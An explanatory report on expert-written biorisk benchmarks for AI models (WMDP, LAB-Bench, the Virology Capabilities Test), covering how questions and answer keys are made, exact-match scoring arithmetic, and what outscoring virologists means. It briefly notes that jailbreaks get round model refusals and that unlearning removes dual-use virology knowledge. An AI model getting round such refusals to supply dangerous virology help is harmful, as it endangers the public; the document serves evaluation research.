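# Hazardous-knowledge tests written by experts, and what they measure once AI models outscore the experts

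## How experts write, check and score these tests

A hazardous-knowledge test is an exam for AI models in a subject where knowledge can do harm as well as good. The usual subject is virology, where the methods a laboratory uses to develop a vaccine overlap with those a malicious group would need to grow a dangerous virus. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. Experts in the field write the questions and agree on an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. A developer or a government body then gives the questions to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and a program compares the model's answers with the key. Usually some human specialists have also taken the exam under stated conditions, and their average score is the expert baseline.

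WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) appear often in the safety reports that companies publish alongside new AI models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the practice of eight AI companies and found that these three were the most common publicly described tests. Leading models now outscore the experts on VCT, WMDP and several parts of LAB-Bench. People disagree about what such scores mean, and much of the disagreement stems from choices the test makers made when writing, checking and scoring the questions.

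### Why developers test with questions

Developers want to know before release whether a model would help somebody do serious damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the development of VCT, writes in *Latest from the FMF* that a critical question is whether the most advanced models could enable malicious actors to carry out dangerous virology work. The timing matters because writing the rules for what a model should refuse, then training and testing the filters, can take months, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that came out with VCT. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI safety institute assessed five large language models from major developers as early as May 2024.

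Researchers can use a harmless task to test how much a model helps people, since they can't give the model to people with bad intentions and see whether those people make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum has co-funded a trial in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with an AI model and the other with the internet alone. The difference between the groups is called uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it.

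Trials like that are the best evidence anyone is likely to get, but they are expensive. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio, sorts the evidence on AI and biological risk into four tiers, from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, question sets and other computer-based tests, laboratory trials with people, and actual incidents, which everyone hopes to avoid. A well-powered trial costs millions of dollars. A question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop, and a fraction of that to run on each new model. SecureBio expects that researchers might manage a proper trial once a year, while new models arrive every few months. It compares computer-based tests to the test-tube studies that fill the gap between theory and clinical trials in drug discovery.

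A low score is also easier to interpret than a high one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working sequence of steps. The simplest use of a question set is therefore to rule out dangerous knowledge, but this works only if the testers have made a real effort to draw out what the model can do. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a model is far worse here than raising a false alarm.

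No single exam covers everything an attacker would have to get right. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai says SecureBio aims for each test to measure one specific capability, with enough tests to cover a whole route to harm. Different groups made WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT for different purposes, and the three test quite different capabilities.

### WMDP and the proxy question

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's 2024 announcement of the test, a consortium of more than twenty universities, consultancies and companies worked on it. The announcement gives two purposes for the work, which were to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and to give researchers a way to measure "unlearning", which means removing a body of knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

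A public list of questions about making weapons, with the right answers, would help people who want to make them. Li and colleagues therefore wrote each question about a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous knowledge, which is why the name includes the word "proxy". If the secret were the recipe for a particular wedding cake, for example, an examiner could ask about the plain sponge from which it developed, a similar cake from the same bakery, or the icing alone. Somebody who did well on all of these could probably bake the cake, but the questions and answers would not reveal the recipe.

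The writers began with threat models, descriptions of the stages an attacker would have to go through, and used them to derive questions that an attacker might run into along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts could flag any question they thought too sensitive, which removed it from the set immediately. In biology and chemistry, which raised most of the concerns, two further specialists judged each question for sensitivity. Lawyers then assessed the whole set against US export controls. The work cost more than $200,000.

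Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions were a fair proxy. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This evidence is useful but rather thin, because it covers only two models and compares one set of questions with another. It doesn't show how either set relates to what a person could do in a laboratory.

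WMDP had 4,157 questions at launch. A later abstract by Li and colleagues gives 3,668, the number most people now cite. Ho and Berg count 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions in the smaller version, which leaves 1,987, more than half, on computer security, but the biology part comes up most in debates about AI and pandemics.

Each question has four options, one of them correct. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run evaluations, includes a version of the test, *WMDP*, that scores models by accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picks the option marked correct. A solver who knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing, while one who can rule out two wrong options on each question and guesses between the other two gets about 50%.

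Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, which should bring its test score down to the level of guessing. Companies normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round the refusal with a specially written prompt, called a "jailbreak". A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the method also removed basic knowledge of virology, and the model's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

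A test with this second purpose needs to be public and to have many questions that a program can mark in seconds. Ho and Berg suspect that this is why the questions often remind them of a science quiz. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of their biology questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training, and that a four-option question cannot distinguish a model that has memorised a fact from one that understands it.

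### LAB-Bench and the planted error

FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that wants to automate scientific research, originally built LAB-Bench to test whether a model could help a working biologist. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) presents 2,457 questions in eight categories and contrasts them with earlier science exams, which mostly measure knowledge. The questions were meant to measure whether a model can carry out research tasks, such as finding a result in a paper or reading a figure. AI companies later used parts of the set in their reports on biological risk, reasoning that a model able to help with legitimate research might also help someone who wants to cause harm.

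Four categories appear most often in those reports. ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. SeqQA requires operations on DNA and protein sequences. FigQA requires drawing conclusions from a figure in a paper. The Cloning Scenarios are multi-step problems about joining pieces of DNA so that cells will copy them, and FutureHouse expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for each. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and held back the other 20% so that it could later check whether a model had simply learned the published ones. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* lists 108 public questions in ProtocolQA, 600 in SeqQA, 181 in FigQA and 33 of the original 41 Cloning Scenarios.

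The questions are multiple-choice because FutureHouse did not trust models in 2024 to grade free-text answers. Unusually, they include an option that says there is insufficient information to answer, which allows three scores. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by all questions. Coverage is the share of questions the solver attempted by choosing any other option. Precision is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions attempted. A model that faces 100 questions, attempts 80 and gets 60 right has an accuracy of 60%, a coverage of 80% and a precision of 75%. Figures from reports that use different scores may not be comparable, because a cautious model can have high precision and low accuracy. On the Cloning Scenarios, for example, Rodriques found that some models beat chance on precision by declining the hard questions and guessing on the easy ones, without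 being able to work out the answer to any of them.

To write a ProtocolQA question, the writer deliberately introduces an error into a working protocol. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the test's successor, which extends the original approach. An expert takes a protocol, often from a public collection, and changes one thing in it, such as an incubation temperature. The change has to be serious enough that the experiment would clearly fail. The expert then writes a short story about somebody who followed the altered protocol and got a bad result, and asks what went wrong.

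A cooking example, invented for this report, shows the idea. In a yoghurt recipe, the cook heats the milk, lets it cool to 43 °C, stirs in a spoonful of live yoghurt and keeps it warm overnight. The question writer changes 43 to 80 and says the milk was still liquid in the morning. The solver has to see that milk at 80 °C killed the culture, and reject options about the shape of the bowl or the brand of milk.

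Producing the answer key takes almost no extra work, because the writer introduced the error and doesn't need to poll colleagues to identify it. A clever solver might still find a second fault that explains the result equally well, which is presumably why the instructions insist on an unambiguous failure. Ho and Berg doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people make at the bench, and they point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol. Their second objection seems to miss part of the questions' purpose, since a person whose experiment has failed often has the right instructions and still needs to find the mistake. In that case, however, the mistake is in what the person did, whereas ProtocolQA puts it in the written protocol.

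### From 500 virology questions to 322

VCT, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025, focuses on that kind of trouble. Its questions come from real experiments that went wrong. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist on the project explains that much of what makes laboratory work succeed is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. VCT was meant to imitate the conversation in which a doctoral student shows pictures of a failed experiment to several older colleagues and asks what they would try next.

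The makers first limited the test to virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. They left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology they considered too hazardous to put in an exam.

Staff then recruited contributors, who needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience in virology and had just under six on average. Cold emails brought in a fair number, but staff had more success at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where they could explain the project to dozens of virologists in person. By the end of the submission phase, 68 experts had submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience.

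Other experts then checked each question's answer and edited its wording in a double-blind review, where neither the writer nor the reviewers knew who the others were. This review creates the answer key, and SecureBio acknowledges that every scenario represents "a few virologists' consensus on the right way to solve a problem".

In the last filter, non-experts tried to answer the questions with web search, and the makers removed any question the non-experts could answer. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof". Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes a related earlier argument over models that scored in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions. Some people found the scores alarming, while others replied that such exams measure only how well a model can repeat what anybody could have looked up. That objection is weaker for questions that non-experts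 couldn't answer with web search.

The filter can also make the answer key harder to check. If a patient outsider cannot find the answer online, there may be no published source to check the key against, so the key depends more on the judgement of the people who wrote and reviewed the question. VCT writers often have only their experience to support an answer, whereas ProtocolQA writers can point to the altered line.

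More than a third of the submissions were dropped during review, editing and search filtering, leaving 322 questions. Of these, 221 include an image, such as a photograph of cells under a microscope, and 101 are text only.

Accounts of VCT differ on how many experts contributed to it. SecureBio counts 68, who submitted the original pool of over 500 questions. AI Frontiers says the finished test of 322 questions was "co-developed with" 57. Both figures could be right if all the questions from eleven of the submitters were cut, but neither account confirms this. It is therefore safest to use 68 for the submission phase and to treat 57 as the figure the makers' side gave for the finished test.

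For the expert baseline, virologists answered sets of questions matched to the areas they said they knew best. They had not written or reviewed any of the questions in their own set, and they could use the internet. A model can then take the same set as each expert, which shows how many experts it outscores in their own areas. This favors the experts more than a general exam would, because a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another.

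Baselines for the other two tests are looser. FutureHouse let its human solvers use any tool except AI chatbots, but many did not think the laborious Cloning Scenarios were worth the time, and Rodriques warns that the human score there may be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists. Ho and Berg take the human figure for the biology part of WMDP from a separate 2025 study by other researchers. Depending on the test, "expert" may therefore mean a specialist working in a chosen field or a contractor who skipped the hard questions.

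The tests also differ in who can see them. Anyone can download WMDP, while VCT is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology. According to SecureBio, answers that circulate freely can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, but outsiders can't scrutinize a set that stays fully private.

### The arithmetic of exact-match scoring

VCT questions exist in three formats. The solver picks the one right option from a list, writes a free answer that a grader marks against a rubric, or selects every true statement from a list. SecureBio recommends the last format, called multiple-response, and used it for the expert baseline. According to Ho and Berg, it is also the hardest format for models. News reports that call VCT a multiple-choice test tend to give the false impression that each question has one right answer in four, which makes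 the human scores look absurd.

The marking rule for these questions is exact-match scoring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a developer's tests of its own model on several SecureBio exams, including a 2026 revision of VCT, states it as a formula:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions. For question i, Sᵢ is the set of statements that the answer key marks as true, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the solver selected. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so a partly correct answer gets no credit. The score is the sum of these values divided by N.

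Here is an invented item with seven statements. A loaf made with dried yeast has come out flat and dense. Which of the following could explain it?

- A. The water was close to boiling when the baker added the yeast.
- B. The yeast was several years past its date.
- C. The baker stirred the dough with a wooden spoon.
- D. The dough had only ten minutes to rise.
- E. The flour came in a paper bag.
- F. The dough stood in a kitchen as cold as a fridge.
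- G. The baker heated the oven beforehand.

The correct answer is A, B, D and F. A solver who selects only A, B and D has judged six of the seven statements correctly and clearly understands the problem, but scores zero. A solver who selects only the wooden spoon also scores zero, so the final percentage does not distinguish between the two.

In return, the format almost eliminates lucky guesses. Seven statements allow 128 (2^7) selections, so a solver who guesses each statement at random gets the question right less than 1% of the time. Random guessing on WMDP earns about a quarter of the marks.

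The all-or-nothing principle leads to some practical rules that can change a model's score for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In Reflection AI's runs, refusals counted as wrong answers, as did replies that broke off before selecting an answer. The instructions also showed models an answer format with a dollar sign before the placeholder for the chosen letters. Some models copied the dollar sign along with their letters, and the marking program treated those answers as missing until the testers corrected for it.

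The larger effect is arithmetical. Suppose a solver judges each statement correctly with probability p, and suppose that the judgements are independent, so that a mistake on one statement makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting all n statements right is then p multiplied by itself n times. With seven statements and p = 0.8, that is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. With p = 0.9 it is about 48%. Reflection AI reports between four and ten statements per question in the revised VCT, and the length of the list makes a large difference:

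| Correct on each statement | 4 statements | 7 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% | 60% |

These numbers are close to the published ones. The virologists in the VCT baseline averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. If every question had seven statements and the independence assumption held, those scores would correspond to judging about 81% and 89% of statements correctly. Reading the 22% as a school mark would badly underestimate the virologists.

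The independence assumption is certainly false to some degree. All the statements in a question concern one scenario, so a solver who misreads the photograph will probably get several of them wrong, and one who has struggled with the same problem before may get them all right. Solvers also know some topics better than others. Suppose a solver judges 95% of statements correctly on half of the questions and 65% on the other half. The average is still 80%, but with seven statements per question the exact-match score is about 37%, well above the 21% in the table. When mistakes cluster, experts can reach the same 22% with fewer correct judgements overall, so the 81% above is probably too high, as is the model's 89%. Working out by how much would require the answers to individual statements.

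The arithmetic also affects comparisons between people and machines. In the simple case, a solver who improves from 80% to 90% accuracy per statement more than doubles their score, from 21% to 48%. A model that scores twice as high as the experts may therefore be ten percentage points more accurate on individual statements. Going from 80% to 90% raises the number of correct judgements by only an eighth but halves the number of mistakes, and someone with a failed experiment and a list of seven possible causes might care more about the mistakes.

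## The view that beating the experts shows expert-level knowledge

VCT's developers largely accept its scores as a measure of practical knowledge. They argue that a model that outscores virologists on practical virology questions has the practical knowledge of a virologist. The April 2025 AI Frontiers article that presented their argument calls a VCT score "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability".

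### The makers' case

In the best-known comparison, o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists scored 22.1%, but these scores aren't fully comparable because o3 answered the whole test, while each virologist answered only a selection of questions matched to their specialties. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that virologist's selection, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

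VCT also separates experts from other people, as a test of expertise should. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 60 of the questions to ten people, most of them with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. When these novices could search the internet but not use an AI model, they scored 5.1%, even with up to an hour and a half per question. The same paper gives the experts' score as 22.2%. If each question contains seven independent statements, as assumed earlier, the novices judged about 65% of statements correctly and the virologists about 81%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 5.1% is rough because it comes from only ten novices, but novices with internet access clearly scored well below virologists.

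Sceptics often reply that no AI could match an experienced biologist, because so much of what the biologist knows is physical skill or intuition. SecureBio answers that people have written down much of this knowledge, scattered across papers, online forums and patents, and that training a model on all of it is something like letting it talk with hundreds of specialists. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written when he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe says the group's studies have found that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, but he gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

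The virologists seem to have thought the questions realistic. SecureBio later asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance would help them in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains in productivity. All of them also said they did not use such models at work, so their expectations were not based on experience.

AI Frontiers argues that companies should not wait for scores far above the expert average before they worry. A working virologist already has enough skill to cause serious harm yet scores below today's leading models, so a test with that threshold would clear the virologist too. This is a good argument, but it depends on the expert average of 22.1% being a fair measure of what a virologist knows. If the virologists were rushed or bored, a model could reach 22.1% while knowing much less than they do.

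### VCT scores from 2024 to late 2026

According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The public did not learn of this until VCT came out fourteen months later.

Most of the scores below come from SecureBio. The comparisons of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1 with virologists come from AI Frontiers. The score for o1 comes from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), a review of three companies' safety reports.

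| Model | VCT score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| o1 | 35% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 during a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The model outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. The best score had risen by only about eight points in the year since o3, which had scored nine points higher than o1. Each new generation of models may be improving less, but mistakes in the answer key would also slow the rise in scores.

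Websites that collect test results list a much higher score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) confirms this score in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* and reports 65.5% for the earlier Grok 4.5. That would put Grok 4.6 fifteen points above GPT-5.5, but SpaceXAI reports only an accuracy, without the answer format, the number of questions or a human score for comparison.

The question format greatly affects scores. In its safety report on o3, OpenAI used a version of VCT in which each question has a single right answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. That version also drew on an early question set that differed slightly from the final one. SecureBio later ran both models on the multiple-response version, which the virologists had taken, and got 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, hiding a real improvement.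 Grok 4.6 leads o3 by about eight points if SpaceXAI used the single-answer format, and by nearly 24 if it used the multiple-response one. Until SpaceXAI says which it used, Grok 4.6's 67.4% should not be compared with the virologists' 22.1%.

SecureBio's comparisons avoid this problem because it runs every model in the same configuration. It now publishes the results on a dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and lists as one of its two main findings that leading models have passed the human baselines. GPT-5.5 also outscored experts on tests that SecureBio modelled on VCT. It scored 56.2% on one about basic molecular biology and 64.7% on one about work with human pathogens, while Zhang and colleagues report expert averages of 32.5% and 31.0%, somewhat higher than on VCT.

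### Results on other biology tests

Justen (2025), in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, and averaging the runs reduces some of the effect of that variation, but not the effect of chance in which questions or experts were chosen.

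On the VCT questions without images, the best score more than quadrupled over those two and a half years, and o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists. Leading models also matched or passed experts on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, the biology part of WMDP, and the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Scores on the biology part of WMDP had levelled off well below 100%. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference, but models with a built-in mode for longer reasoning usually did better when they used it.

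Justen is also a co-author of the VCT paper, so the study isn't an outside check on that test. A study from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, comes closer. *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models* (Dev and colleagues, 2025) also found leading models approaching or exceeding experts on tests of biological knowledge. Reed and colleagues relied on the RAND study for human scores that the WMDP makers had not collected. AI Frontiers reports an expert score of 60% on WMDP, against about 87% for o1.

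Five members of the RAND team returned to the subject in August 2026 in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each solver from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many tasks no longer helped to distinguish the models, as happens when every strong model gets a question right. But a set of hard tasks still separated them, and recent gains were concentrated in those tasks, which the team had reason to think were relevant to real risks. This partly supports the makers of VCT, because it suggests that models were doing more than correcting their last few mistakes on easy questions.

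Human scores can also change how a company's report reads. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores for the report's six biology and chemistry tests, and found the model ahead on three and plausibly level on the other three. However, the VCT comparison was uneven. As Reed and colleagues point out, the virologists' score came from the multiple-response version and Gemini's from the version with one right answer.

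### Who the experts were

The virologists who contributed to VCT had just under six years of research experience on average, though "expert virologist" suggests someone who runs a laboratory. For many scientists, that much experience means the end of a doctorate or the first job after it. Some of the contributors probably also took the test, since AI Frontiers specifies that nobody answered questions they had helped to write or review. SecureBio describes the colleagues a doctoral student would consult as having two to twenty years of practice in a technique, so the typical virologist in the baseline would be among the more junior of them.

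The group was also small. SecureBio and AI Frontiers report that the models released up to April 2025 outscored 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the virologists. If these are head counts, the group must have had at least 36 people to produce all six figures. In a group of 36, o3, the model at 94%, would have lost to two people, and each virologist would count for nearly three percentage points. If the 36 were a random sample of the profession, the true share of virologists whom o3 would beat could plausibly be between about 81% and 99%. They weren't a random sample, because SecureBio recruited them by email and at a conference.

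The small group may also explain why, in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored fewer virologists than o1 did (81% against 89%) despite scoring higher on the whole test. With 36 people, that gap is a difference of three virologists.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that SecureBio staff helped to write, warns that small samples produce noisy baselines (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It asks companies to report at least the number of test-takers and their qualifications. In an extreme case, from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the model outscored every expert except one on World Class Biology, a test of very rare specialist knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions.

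### Half an hour per question

Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything they found helpful except AI models and their own colleagues. That is reasonable for an exam question, but a virologist whose own experiment has failed might spend days looking through old notebooks and running a quick check before deciding on a cause.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to AI models scored 27.7% on VCT, above the virologists' 22.2%. The comparison is complicated by the time limits, because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the virologists had. More time hardly changed the scores of novices who had only the internet, but it might help virologists more, because they know what to look for.

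Motivation is harder to measure. A virologist has less reason to be careful when answering a stranger's question than when their own samples or thesis depend on the answer, and under exact-match scoring, one careless tick loses the whole question.

LAB-Bench offers the clearest evidence that effort affects the experts' scores. Many of its human solvers skipped the Cloning Scenarios because the work wasn't worth their time. Justen reports that models have matched the experts on those questions, but the experts' score partly reflects people who didn't try. Models don't skip questions for being tedious, which is useful to somebody who needs an answer but isn't the same as having expert knowledge.

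### Two expert scores for ProtocolQA

Reports give an expert score of either 79% or 54% for ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about errors in laboratory protocols. Both scores are genuine, but they come from different versions of the test.

The 79% is for the original version, in which the solver chooses from a list of options. AI Frontiers compares it with o3's 78%, which is nearly a tie. OpenAI later removed the options, so the solver has to write down what went wrong. The 54% comes from a new group of experts who took this version. A list of options helps people a great deal, because one of the options is the planted error and a reader may recognise a mistake they couldn't have found alone.

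OpenAI's 54% is also the experts' consensus score, while the median expert scored 42%. GPT-5.3 Codex, a 2026 model, scored 43.8%. A company could therefore truthfully report that the model had or had not outscored the experts, depending on which expert score it chose.

SpaceXAI reports scores of 87.0% for Grok 4.5 and 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on an open-answer version of ProtocolQA. Both are far above 54%, but SpaceXAI doesn't describe how it graded the answers, and lenient grading could explain part of the gap. The newer model's lower score is also strange, because Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions, 80.7% to 71.1%. If SpaceXAI used the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, the seven-point drop could easily be chance.

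### One virologist or several

The ban on asking colleagues may be the most important of these conditions. VCT imitates a student's conversation with several colleagues, but the virologists who took it weren't allowed to consult any. SecureBio attributes the models' success to "the wisdom of the crowd", absorbed from the writing of many specialists. If that is right, VCT compares one person's knowledge with the pooled knowledge of a profession.

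A different test suggests how much experts can gain by pooling their answers. OpenAI's safety report on o1 gives results for multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how. The median expert scored 57%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus.

Nobody has published a team score for VCT, but the simple model of seven independent statements gives a rough idea of one. If each virologist judges about 81% of statements correctly and three of them vote on every statement, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The exact-match score then rises from 22% to just under half, which is higher than o3's score. Five virologists would score around two-thirds, well above GPT-5.5. These figures are certainly too high, because virologists learn from the same papers and teachers and so share many of their mistakes. The colleagues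 would also be voting on questions outside their own specialties. Still, the models' lead over the experts could shrink a good deal, or disappear, if the experts could discuss their answers.

The makers reply, fairly, that most people don't have a team. SecureBio observes that a first-year student can now describe a failed experiment to a model, show it a picture and get advice comparable to a senior colleague's. AI Frontiers makes the same point about misuse, and estimates that a few hundred people come from top virology programmes while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. For someone working alone, the useful comparison is between the model and the one virologist they might conceivably persuade to help.

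That reply works for the claim that a model can stand in for a single specialist on questions of this kind. People often repeat the result as a broader claim, that models know more than virologists do, which the reply doesn't support. Donoughe's remark that scientists overestimate how much they agree is also relevant, since a team that can't agree gains little from voting. SecureBio may be able to measure the gain from voting without recruiting anyone. Wherever at least three virologists answered the same question, it could count their votes on each statement and mark the majority's answer against the key.

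## The view that the answer key can only measure agreement with its authors

Even if SecureBio counted the votes of a whole panel of virologists, it would have to mark the result against a key that other virologists wrote. That key records what its authors believed, so agreeing with it means being right only where they were right. A solver loses marks for correctly disagreeing with them and gains none for knowing things they knew too little to ask about. On this view, a score above the experts shows that a model is good at agreeing with the authors, and doesn't reflect what it knows beyond them.

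### Finding the consensus

SecureBio, which helped make VCT, holds a version of this view. It concluded from the first results that individual experts were worse than it had expected at finding the consensus recorded in the key, while leading models were surprisingly good at it because they had learned from the writing of many specialists. This is a weaker claim than saying that models know more virology than virologists do.

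A solver can outscore every expert without knowing more than the experts do as a group. In an invented example, five cooks take a ten-question quiz. Each cook misses two questions and no two miss the same one, so every cook scores 80% and four of the five get each question right. An apprentice who has read all their notebooks and always gives the most common answer scores 100%, though four of the five cooks already knew each answer.

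The quiz might also ask whether searing a steak seals in the juices. It doesn't, as anyone can find out by weighing seared and unseared steaks before and after cooking, but many cooks learned that it does. If the author of the quiz learned this too, the person who weighed the steaks loses a mark that the apprentice gets.

Models that learn by imitation can behave like the apprentice. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to play chess from records of human games, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when they chose their most probable move almost every time. Choosing this way amounts to a majority vote among the players in the records, so one player's blunder is outvoted by the others. The advantage disappeared when the models picked moves in proportion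 to how often people had played them. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, never surpassed them, and further tests suggested that the vote helps only if the players are varied enough.

The chess models were rated on games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, so repeating a mistake shared by all the human players would have made them lose games. On an exam like VCT, a model could gain marks by repeating a mistake that virologists share.

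Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, took the effect further, using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, and trained a model on their writing. The model got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, 80 of the 100 experts were wrong, but they gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer, shared by the other 20, was usually still the most common.

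Abreu and colleagues note that, in practice, people outside a specialty often share the same misconceptions, in which case a vote fails. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on a topic then comes from people who understand it. But that doesn't help when specialists hold the misconception too.

A model can sometimes know more than the people it learned from. Abreu and colleagues also describe questions that require two facts known to different experts, so no expert could answer them alone. If one cook knows which baker supplies a restaurant and another knows where that baker trained, only somebody who has read both can say where the restaurant's baker trained. A model that combines facts in this way may reach conclusions that nobody has written down. People who know only one of the two facts are unlikely to write a test question about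 such a conclusion.

The history of VCT scores partly fits SecureBio's explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to outscore the median virologist, months before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That early lead probably came from absorbed text. The later rise in scores is harder to attribute to consensus alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues deliberately excluded from their analysis the training that developers give a chatbot after the imitation stage, and newer models may earn some of their marks by working out the answer.

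Results on World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, give a stronger reason to doubt this view. Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller writes that success on the test often depends on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching. PhD-level biologists averaged under 15%, while GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. If only a handful of people know something and few of them have written about it, there is hardly a majority opinion for a model to reproduce. Some of these insights may have been in the model's training text, in sources that search engines rank badly, but it would be hard to explain a score of 53% that way.

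SecureBio probably already has the data to test its explanation. If models mostly reproduce the majority view, they should do well on statements where most of the virologists agreed with the key and badly where most disagreed. A model that often matched the key where most of the virologists disagreed with it would not just be reproducing the majority view.

### Outscoring the authors

Virologists who retook their own questions would get them all right, apart from lapses of memory, because their answers are the key, so nobody could outscore them. The expert baseline excludes questions the test-taker wrote, so its 22.1% is how often individual virologists matched answers that other virologists had agreed on. A model that beats that figure has outperformed people like the authors on questions those people didn't write.

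The difference is small for any one author. If 57 people wrote the 322 questions, each wrote about six. An author who got full marks on those six and 22.1% on the rest would score between 23% and 24% on the whole test, less than half of GPT-5.5's score. As a group, though, the authors score 100% by definition, 48 points more than GPT-5.5. The model's score doesn't show how much of that gap is due to its own mistakes and how much is due to the authors' mistakes.

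Scores still depend on the test's authors even when models answer in their own words. In World Class Biology, an expert writes a reference explanation for each question and a list of points a good answer must contain or avoid. Reflection AI had three language models judge each answer against those materials and took the majority verdict. A model that gave a better explanation than the expert's but left out a required point could still lose the mark. The judges might recognise the better explanation, but their task was to compare it with the expert's.

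### When experts can no longer write the key

Scientists now write the questions for these tests, and other scientists check them. Donoughe argued in 2026 that this method will eventually stop working, because experts can't supply the right answers once AI systems outperform the most capable scientists. Tests built this way would then have no dynamic range left, meaning they couldn't show which of two such systems is more capable.

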